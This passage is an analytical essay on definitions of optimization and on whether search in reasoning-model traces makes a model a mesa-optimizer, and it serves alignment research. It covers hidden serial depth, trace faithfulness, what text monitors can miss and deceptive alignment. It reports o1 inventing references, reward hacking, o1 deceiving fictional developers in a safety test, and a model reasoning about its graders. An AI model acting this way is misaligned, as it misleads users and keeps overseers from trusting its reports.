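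Flint's definition includes a growing tree, which the 2019 definition excludes. Hubinger and colleagues say that plants are not trying to achieve anything and only carry out heuristics that evolution selected. Flint calls a tree an optimizing system because it grows toward its full size even if somebody removes branches or cuts through the trunk. The tree does not divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The bottle cap also fails Flint's test, but for a different reason, which is that water that gets out of the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

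A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets Flint's definition, which many people will find too broad. Flint replies that optimization comes in degrees. A robot that pushes the ball over obstacles makes the system robust against many more disturbances than gravity does. *Defining optimization* similarly accepts such simple cases as optimizers but treats agents as the more interesting class.

Flint's definition is easier to test than the 2019 one, because an experimenter can disturb a system and see whether it recovers. But this test would not answer Hubinger's question, because two networks could recover equally well from every disturbance tried even if only one of them were searching.

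### Optimizing now or in advance

Beren (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, divides optimization by when the work happens. A *direct* optimizer works out the best response to each new situation when it arises. In simple notation, with s for the situation, a for an action and U for the objective, it computes

a* = argmax_a U(s, a)

which means the action with the highest score. An *amortized* optimizer does its work beforehand. Training adjusts the parameters θ of a function f so that it reproduces good solutions to many past situations:

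θ* = argmin_θ Σ_i L(f_θ(s_i), a_i)

Here L measures how far the function's output is from the known solution a_i. In a new situation the system only evaluates f_θ(s), which takes little computation. "Amortized" refers to spreading the heavy computation of training over many uses.

A chess program that builds a tree of moves on every turn is a direct optimizer, while a network that outputs a move after a single pass is an amortized one. Many systems combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searched a tree but used trained networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Beren thinks people are hybrids too, acting automatically in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

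Whether the single-pass chess network counts as an optimizer depends on the definition. Beren calls it an amortized optimizer. Under the 2019 definition, it is an optimizer only if it searches somewhere inside that pass. The table lists the verdicts on this and other cases, some of which come from the researchers themselves, while the rest follow from their definitions. For the last three rows, Flint's system has to include both the machine and the target or game, and the opponent has to be beatable.

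| System | Hubinger and colleagues | Demski | Flint | Beren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | Neither | No | Neither |
| Ball in a valley | No | Neither | Yes | Neither |
| Growing tree | No | Control | Yes | Neither |
| Missile guided by formulas | No | Control | Yes | Neither |
| Chess network, one pass per move | Only if it searches inside | Control | Yes | Amortized |
| Chess program with tree search | Yes | Selection inside control | Yes | Direct |

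Beren expects direct and amortized optimizers to pose different dangers. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can find a plan unlike anything it has done before. An amortized optimizer depends on how well its training generalizes, so its behavior should stay closer to what it learned. In these terms, the worry about mesa-optimizers is that training an amortized function might create a direct optimizer inside it. Beren thinks this is hard because a single forward pass has fixed depth.

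Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training would favor such a thing. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Suppose training supplies P bits in total, the network will face N situations that each need a different policy, and a built-in search would add x bits in every situation but cost training f(x) bits to create. Each situation then receives

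(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P = 1,000, and building a search uses 600 of it but adds 20 bits in each situation. With 10 situations, putting all of P into heuristics gives each situation 100 bits, while building the search and dividing the remaining 400 gives 40 + 20 = 60. With 100 situations, heuristics give 10 bits each and the search gives 4 + 20 = 24. Search therefore compares better with heuristics as the task becomes more varied. This fits their observation that simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, while the best chess and go programs of the time used hand-coded search.

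The model assumes that a search takes about the same training effort to build whatever the task. A commenter disputed this, pointing out that many problems that are very hard in general become easy when they have a special structure. A good optimizer therefore needs knowledge of its domain, which training also has to provide. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that this effort varies, but expected it to vary less than the amount of optimization that different tasks need.

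### Search that accepts any goal

Another possible test is whether the system does general-purpose search, which johnswentworth illustrated with a trip to the grocery store. This kind of search can take any of a broad range of goals or problems and return a plan that does well on it. A chess program is clearly an optimizer under the 2019 definition, but it fails this test because it can't be given other problems, such as planning a shopping trip.

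A program that uses algebra to find the lowest point of a curve can handle a large class of curves and returns the best answer for each. But routine algebra involves no search, so Hubinger and colleagues would presumably not count the program as an optimizer.

In online discussion, critics said that this notion was too broad, since a lookup table also solves problems. johnswentworth answered that it excludes methods that work on only a few problems. Another critic doubted that human problem solving counts as search. Gradient descent or A* may evaluate millions of candidates, while a person might consider a few dozen and rely on analogies for the rest. johnswentworth considers the human approach a more advanced form of search.

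Generality matters for safety because a network with a general search routine could apply it to goals that never came up in training. If training produced the routine suddenly, the network's abilities might also increase suddenly.

### Heuristics with some search in them

All these definitions are easiest to apply to systems with clearly separated parts, which trained networks may not have. Some alignment researchers expect a network to contain no separate search module, only a large stack of heuristics with fragments of search mixed in. They compare it to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to work through a tree of possibilities and has to rely on an impression of the position. Years of play formed that impression, including many games with time to calculate, so the move approximates the result of a search that the grandmaster isn't carrying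 out.

The argument for this view is partly about space. A tree search repeats the same operation many times, but a network that passes information once through its layers cannot reuse a layer. It would need a copy of the operation at each depth, and heuristics that cover most cases would take up less room. One reply is that networks can pack many functions into the same neurons, so there might be room for a few extra copies.

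The view can be tested. If it is right, a language model should use different internal circuits for chess and go, although one tree-search algorithm could play both. The view also implies that no sharp line separates networks that optimize from networks that don't. Search-like abilities would grow gradually, which would give researchers time to study the problem but no clear warning sign.

Commenters on the paper by Hubinger and colleagues debated whether heuristics can replace search altogether. One thought that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. Another proposed a game as a counterexample. The player starts with a random string of characters. On each turn, the player adds A or B to the string and replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash, a code that looks random. The player wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. Nothing about the string suggests which letter to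 add, so the player has to try out sequences. The first commenter then limited the claim to realistic tasks, but admitted not knowing how to define them.

The second commenter suggested that learning is a realistic task and seems to need search. The first replied that people learn well without search, depending on how loosely one uses the word. This surprised the second commenter, who had been watching their child play logic puzzles. With each new game, the child used trial and error on the board and often had to backtrack. The parent did much the same mentally. As the child gained experience, she recognized solutions earlier, sometimes as soon as she saw the puzzle.

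The first commenter agreed that simulating moves and their consequences seems like search when the player knows the rules, but thought that people usually lack a model that good of their situation and need some other method. So the disagreement was mostly about how often people search. The child went back to trial and error when the puzzles became harder and her intuitions failed.

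## Whether search in a written trace makes a model a mesa-optimizer

Training produces a reasoning model, and some of that model's traces record a search. It may seem to follow that the model is a mesa-optimizer, a learned model that is itself an optimizer. Reaching that conclusion takes four premises:

1. The trace generates candidates, evaluates them and uses the evaluations to select one.
2. The trace is part of the system, so the search is internal.
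3. The standard behind the evaluations is an objective represented in the system.
4. The model learned that objective in training and did not simply take it from the prompt.

The first three premises apply the 2019 definition of an optimizer to a trace. That definition doesn't restrict where the objective comes from, so a strict reader could call the model a mesa-optimizer on those three premises alone. The fourth matters because Hubinger and colleagues were worried about objectives that emerge in training and differ from what the developers intended, and a goal supplied in a user's prompt is not that kind of objective.

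Most of the debate has been about o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which came out in September 2024.

### Search in the trace or search in training

In December 2024, Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argued that o1 answers by writing one long chain of thought. Many people had at first thought it ran a tree search while answering, as go programs do. According to the article, the only search happens during training, when reinforcement learning tries out many outputs and strengthens those that earn a reward. OpenAI had published a chart showing that accuracy rises with the computing power spent on an answer, which suggested that the company could control the amount of search. Interconnects pointed out that anyone could produce such a chart without a search program, by sampling many answers, sorting them by length and plotting the accuracy for each length.

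If all the searching happens in training, the base optimizer does it and the model is only the product, like a bottle cap that someone designed. But text can contain search even without a tree-search program. The search for 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8 fits in a single string, including the return to the start. Interconnects quotes OpenAI as saying that o1 learns to try a different approach when the current one isn't working. A search in training can produce a model that itself searches, and such a model is called a "mesa-optimizer".

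A more serious objection is that the written text may not contribute to the model's answer. William Merrill, a researcher on the experiments with dots, told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees a chain of thought is meaningful. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful ones. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes how useless text could survive training. If a model is learning to approve or reject loan applications under a rule it doesn't know, such as approving every Canadian, some of its early traces will happen to accompany rewarded decisions. Training then reinforces the phrases in those traces, whether or not they helped. An evaluation in a trace could have survived in the same way.

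The experiments on editing and resampling traces rebut this objection for some passages and support it for others. When a model works out how many binary digits a number has, its decision to check the first answer changes the result, but when it recalls the meaning of a term, going through the options probably doesn't. The first premise is therefore true of particular traces and has to be judged for each trace, not for reasoning models in general.

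### What counts as inside the system

A written trace is outside the system if the system is the network during a single forward pass, but inside it if the system also includes the growing text and the software that picks each token.

| | Network in one forward pass | Network plus its text loop |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | The question and the text so far | The question |
| Puts out | One token | A trace and an answer |
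| Steps it can do in a row | Limited by the number of layers | Grows with the length of the trace |
| Where candidates can be | Activations | Activations and text |
| Is a written search internal? | No | Yes |

These two descriptions came into conflict in an online discussion about whether evolution is a good analogy for training. One writer argued that evolution was much more likely than training to produce general-purpose optimization. A neuron in the human cortex fires roughly 240 million times during a person's reproductive years, while a unit in a language model fires once per training example, so evolution is more likely to favor machinery that works by repetition. A commenter asked whether a long chain of thought, with its many forward passes, was a looping algorithm too. The writer agreed that it was, but said this was different from running an explicit optimization algorithm within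 one pass.

Another commenter replied that the argument about repetition then counts against o1. Training on whole traces makes each example far longer, so every unit fires many more times before the model gets any feedback. This seems right for models like R1. In DeepSeek's training, a single score covers the entire output, so training selects for what the network and its text achieve together. That is a good reason to draw the boundary around the loop they form.

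The loop of network and text is a fair candidate for a learned optimizer because every proposal and judgment in an ordinary trace comes from the network. The surrounding software adds only memory and repetition, by picking tokens according to the network's probabilities and appending them. One could object that if the text counts as part of the optimizer, then perhaps so does the program that manages a Tree of Thoughts, or a person who reads an answer and asks for a better one. But each of these adds part of the search, since the program decides which states to keep and the person decides whether the answer is good enough. A network with a hand-coded search program is therefore not a fair candidate in the same way.

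### How much search fits in one pass

The boundary would matter less if the network could do the whole search in a single pass. An early experiment, now mainly of historical interest, tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Each candidate was a short row of digits and a position in that row, and its value was the digit there. For example, the row 2, 3, 1 with the second position had a value of 3. The models had to name the candidate with the highest value.

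Both models did best when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer with a single letter, GPT-4 Turbo had some success, but only if the instructions came before the list, so that it could work out each value as it read. With the instructions at the end, both models failed. This may be weak evidence about their ability to compare candidates, because GPT-4 Turbo was nearly as bad at finding the value of a single candidate under those conditions. The experimenter also expected trouble because a network can't reuse its layers within a pass, so it needs a separate copy of the value-finding circuit for each candidate it evaluates at a single position in the text.

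A network can get around this problem by doing many things in parallel. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer transformer on graphs of up to 41 points joined by one-way links. Given all the links, a start and a goal, the model had to name the next point on a route to the goal without writing anything else. It was right at least 96% of the time for goals up to 20 steps ahead, provided the training examples covered all these distances evenly and could not be solved by shortcuts.

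Saparov and colleagues worked out the network's method by tracing which earlier positions it drew on. For each point, the network stores the set of points reachable from it. If B is reachable from A, and C from B, the next layer can add C to the set for A. The sets can double in size at every layer, so a few layers cover a long route. The network can then choose a next point from which the goal is reachable. This is search under the working definition, although it involves no backtracking, and it takes place entirely in activations.

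But the ability was hard to learn. As the graphs grew, the share of training runs that succeeded fell to almost zero, and models with up to 60 million parameters did not learn more easily than much smaller ones. When the task was to continue a written depth-first search, three layers were enough for graphs of every size tested, but the models still struggled more as the graphs grew.

Finding a route suits a parallel method, and not every problem does. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how long a chain of dependent steps a network can carry out without producing anything readable. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and define its depth as

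depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (longest path through C)

The minimum is taken only over circuits of reasonable size, because otherwise a giant lookup table could compute anything in very few steps. Nobody can find the true minimum for a real network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. For the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂T, where T is the number of tokens. That comes to 4,490 at the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens, and doubling the length would add only 8. If the model writes 10,000 tokens, it can perform up to 10,000 such computations in a row, or about 45 million steps.

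The bound of 4,490 shows how differently depth grows in a single pass and in a loop, but it doesn't count reasoning steps, since adding up a thousand numbers already uses ten units of depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve some planning problems, including a standard one in which actions have uncertain results.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how long a path models can work out without writing down the steps. Each graph is a star, with several branches of equal length leading out from a central point. The model is given the endpoint of one branch and has to name the first point on that branch. A small transformer learned to do this for branches of up to three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned it for up to five. GPT-5.4, with a few examples in its prompt and its reasoning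 turned off, managed seven. The passing standard was lenient, since a model only had to do detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches. When models could write out the steps, they solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates.

The small transformer in Saparov's study looked much further ahead because its training included easy graphs as well as hard ones. Xu and colleagues trained each model on a single length, so a partly correct method went unrewarded. They conclude that discovering the method is the main difficulty, and their other results support this. The best models trained only on five-step graphs did better than chance on graphs of up to eight steps, while models trained on six-, seven- or eight-step graphs never beat chance. Ordinary training data presumably mixes easy and hard problems, which should help, but GPT-5.4 was trained on such data and still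 could not get past seven steps.

The experiment is more informative about long chains of steps than about search. Xu and colleagues describe the learned method as backtracking, meaning that it follows the links from the target back to the center. Each point on a branch has only one predecessor, so there are no alternatives to choose between or reject. The seven-step limit is therefore a limit on how many steps can be done in sequence. A longer search also requires sequential steps, but a comparison of a few alternatives might fit quite easily in a single pass.

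These limits are specific to today's architectures. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that depth has grown slowly across open-weight models. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who puts the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some proposed designs would change this by passing activations from one step to the next without writing text in between. A model built that way could run the whole search loop internally, so we would not need to decide whether a written trace is part of the system.

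Even for existing designs, the result depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma produces text by revising a draft over many steps. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the model's hidden depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if what passes between the steps is interpretable, and 28.6 times if it isn't. Sheffield and colleagues count ordinary text as readable even if reinforcement learning has made it hard to follow. A low score on their measure therefore means that long computations have to pass through tokens, but a reader may still not understand those tokens.

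### A goal test and an objective

In the game of 24, the goal test scores every candidate 1 or 0 and appears in the text in plain English. If the loop counts as the system, this seems to be as explicit as a represented objective can get.

The standard stated in the trace may not be the one that determines the model's choice, as with the mislabeled maze program and the wrong verdicts of Patel's model. To identify the objective, a researcher has to change the stated standard and see whether the choice changes with it. If the researcher edits the trace to give the target as 25 from some point on, and the model then rejects a line that ends in 24, the model was using the written standard.

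Many evaluations also don't use a single scale. A model drafting a speech may reject one opening because it is dull and another because it is too long. In the discussion about evolution, the writer suggested that a goal stated in words may only nudge a fuzzy process that doesn't precisely represent the end state. That is plausible for speeches, but much less so for problems with a definite test, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of checks. A model can therefore satisfy the third premise on one task and fail it on the next, which makes it hard to classify the model once and for all.

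### Goals from the prompt and goals from training

Suppose a user asks a model for the cheapest train to the coast, and then for the most scenic one. The model's weights are the same both times, but it compares the trains by a different standard. Similarly, a route planner for car journeys is an optimizer that gets a new destination from every user, and nobody supposes that it has a hidden goal of reaching any of them.

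A search that takes its goal from the prompt should therefore count as optimization, but that doesn't settle whether the model has a mesa-objective. Training did instill a tendency to follow the prompt, which could be described as the model's mesa-objective only if the model compares options by how well they follow the prompt. It may instead adopt the goal in the prompt out of a learned habit that involves no search.

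Training's influence on the goal of a search does show when the model departs from the prompt. Models refuse some requests however clearly the user states them, so the weights partly determine which goals a search will serve. When users asked an early version of o1 for references that it couldn't look up, its trace sometimes discussed what a suitable reference would look like, and it then made some up. It seems to have aimed for references that looked right, although the user wanted ones that existed. Reward hacking is similar, because the solution satisfies the grader instead of the request.

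Such departures don't establish that the model has a lasting objective. A model may prefer answers that look right across a whole class of tasks without ever representing that preference as a goal or planning to satisfy it. To show that an objective persists, a researcher would need to find the model applying the same standard under many unrelated prompts, including some where meeting it requires a new plan and conflicts with the instructions. A single trace can't provide this evidence, even if it clearly shows search.

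Demski has raised a related doubt about models that haven't had reinforcement learning. Another writer had suggested that ordinary training on text already produces a mesa-optimizer, one that learns patterns from its prompt as it reads. Demski preferred to call this "mere mesa-induction". A model can write a plan because it predicts that a plan comes next, and he regards even evidence of planning ahead as compatible with pure prediction. The other writer accepted the term but considered induction a restricted kind of optimization. A network trained only to predict text may write out a search because people do. Training on outcomes favors the searches that find the answer, which provides a reason for search beyond imitation, though DeepSeek's results don't show how often a given model needs to search.

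### What people concluded from o1

Before reasoning models appeared, some alignment researchers argued that training would rarely produce search, because heuristics give similar results with much less computation and training favors efficiency. After o1 came out, a critic called this argument ironic, since the industry was now excited about models that generate many ideas and prune them. The critic also thought such a search would be easy to retarget by changing the prompt or whatever does the pruning.

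The researcher who had made the argument stood by it, saying that everyone had expected models to do better with more time to think. The researcher considered this very different from being a mesa-optimizer in the strong sense, which has an explicitly represented goal that somebody could find and replace, and doubted that the first transformative AI systems would be like that. The researcher added that any chatbot could already be retargeted by prompt, and that if this kept working all the way to superintelligence, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem.

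The two sides agree that a model can pursue whatever goal its prompt contains. They disagree about whether the weights contain a separate goal, not about search, and o1's performance is little evidence either way.

Others describe the search as heuristics running in a loop. In Beren's terms, each forward pass is an amortized function learned in training, and a few thousand passes over a growing text together form a direct optimizer. One heuristic produces 8 × 4, another detects that the 7 is unused, and the search is the alternation between them. This view predicts that a model will search only as well as its quick judgments allow. It fits the four-in-a-row players, which seemed to choose moves by a one-step impression of the board. It also explains how researchers who expected only heuristics in a single pass can accept that the whole system searches.

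Demski (2024), in *o1 is a bad idea*, focuses more on what training on whole traces does to the model than on what to call it. His first worry is that this training relies more heavily on reinforcement learning, which brings us closer to a world where a small mistake in specifying the goal leads to disaster. GPT-4 has learned human concepts well enough that a request for a plan to make paperclips doesn't produce a plan to use up the solar system. Demski doubts these concepts would hold up if a system optimized hard against them.

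The other worry is that training may make the trace harder to read. Nobody had trained GPT-4 to prompt itself cleverly, so when step-by-step reasoning improved its answers, the ordinary meaning of the words was probably responsible. Training like o1's rewards any text that leads to better answers, so it may improve the reasoning but may also produce hidden cues or, eventually, a private language. Demski's argument doesn't fit the usual positions, because stronger training could make the search in a trace both more genuine and harder to read.

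Several commenters thought that models like o1 could be the safer option if their traces stayed faithful. One ranked four kinds of system from safest to most dangerous: a language model with little reinforcement learning inside a human-written program, a model with long traces and measures to keep them faithful, a model with long traces and no such measures, and a model that reasons in activations with no text. The commenter expected capability to increase along with danger, and companies to move toward the more dangerous systems. Another commenter questioned how far the language in a trace could drift, because a model that backtracks relies on its ordinary understanding of text to choose the next move.

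Another commenter argued that AI systems mostly learn from frequent feedback, which leaves little room for pursuing power as a means to other ends. Demski replied that o1 was moving toward learning as a chess program does, from wins and losses at the end of a game. He gave the example of a model rewarded only for a complete formal proof. He added that a language model's skills, unlike a chess program's strategies, apply to the real world.

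### What each verdict implies for deception

A deceptively aligned model has an objective that its developers would reject, and it behaves well in training so that they won't change it. Such a model needs to plan, to know something about its training, and to have a goal that extends beyond the current task. A search in a trace is evidence only of the planning. How much it should worry anyone depends on which premise fails:

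| Verdict | What follows for deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| The trace is narration | A deceptive plan could be in the activations, where a monitor that reads text would miss it, but one pass leaves little room for a long plan |
| The search is real, but only the network counts as the system | The model isn't a mesa-optimizer, but it can plan deception just as well; the plan would probably be in the text |
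| The model has no represented objective | It may still cause harm through bad habits, but a deliberate long-term deception is less likely |
| The goal comes from the prompt | The danger lies mainly in harmful or badly worded instructions |
| All four premises hold | The model has a learned goal and can plan for it; deception also requires that the goal conflict with the developers' aims and outlast the task |

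A model can deceive people even when its goal comes from the prompt. In a safety test of o1, evaluators gave the model a goal in its instructions and placed it in a scenario with fictional developers, whom it deceived to pursue that goal. One reader of the results objected to headlines about o1 lying to its developers, because the real developers could have changed the goal by rewriting the prompt. The test shows that o1 can plan a deception, but not that training gave it a goal that would motivate one.

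R1 seems to have much of what deception requires. In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, Fabien Roger (2025) notes that it can reason about consequences, has extensive knowledge of AI training, and has thousands of tokens to plan. It sometimes games its rewards. Yet its traces contain no scheming in regular training environments, and neither do those of R1-Zero, which was not trained to make its traces look harmless. Roger therefore lowered the estimated chance that the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold would scheme from about 25% to about 15%.

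Roger's explanation is that reinforcement learning changes less than one might think. R1 was probably trying its best at math problems within the first ten of its 10,000 or so training steps, and it spent the rest learning which methods work. Most of its knowledge comes from human text, in which people who work hard on a math problem are seldom plotting something else. The same weights produce R1's short answers and its long traces, so a model that is benign in one will tend to be benign in the other. In this account, R1 can search hard within a trace without any goal that lasts beyond that trace.

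The evidence comes from reading traces, so the lack of scheming in them would be less reassuring if the text were narration rather than the actual reasoning. Roger replies that dangerous scheming probably takes more steps than a single pass allows. The case therefore depends on the depth limits and would weaken if models began to reason without text.

A commenter also reported that an experimental OpenAI model reasoned at length about how its graders would score it, and that this reasoning increased and became harder to read as training went on. Roger answered that the examples came from tests designed to tempt the model, and restricted the claim about traces to regular training. The commenter's explanation for R1 was that it has no hidden goals to protect. A model can think constantly about its reward without scheming if its only goal is to do well on the task at hand.
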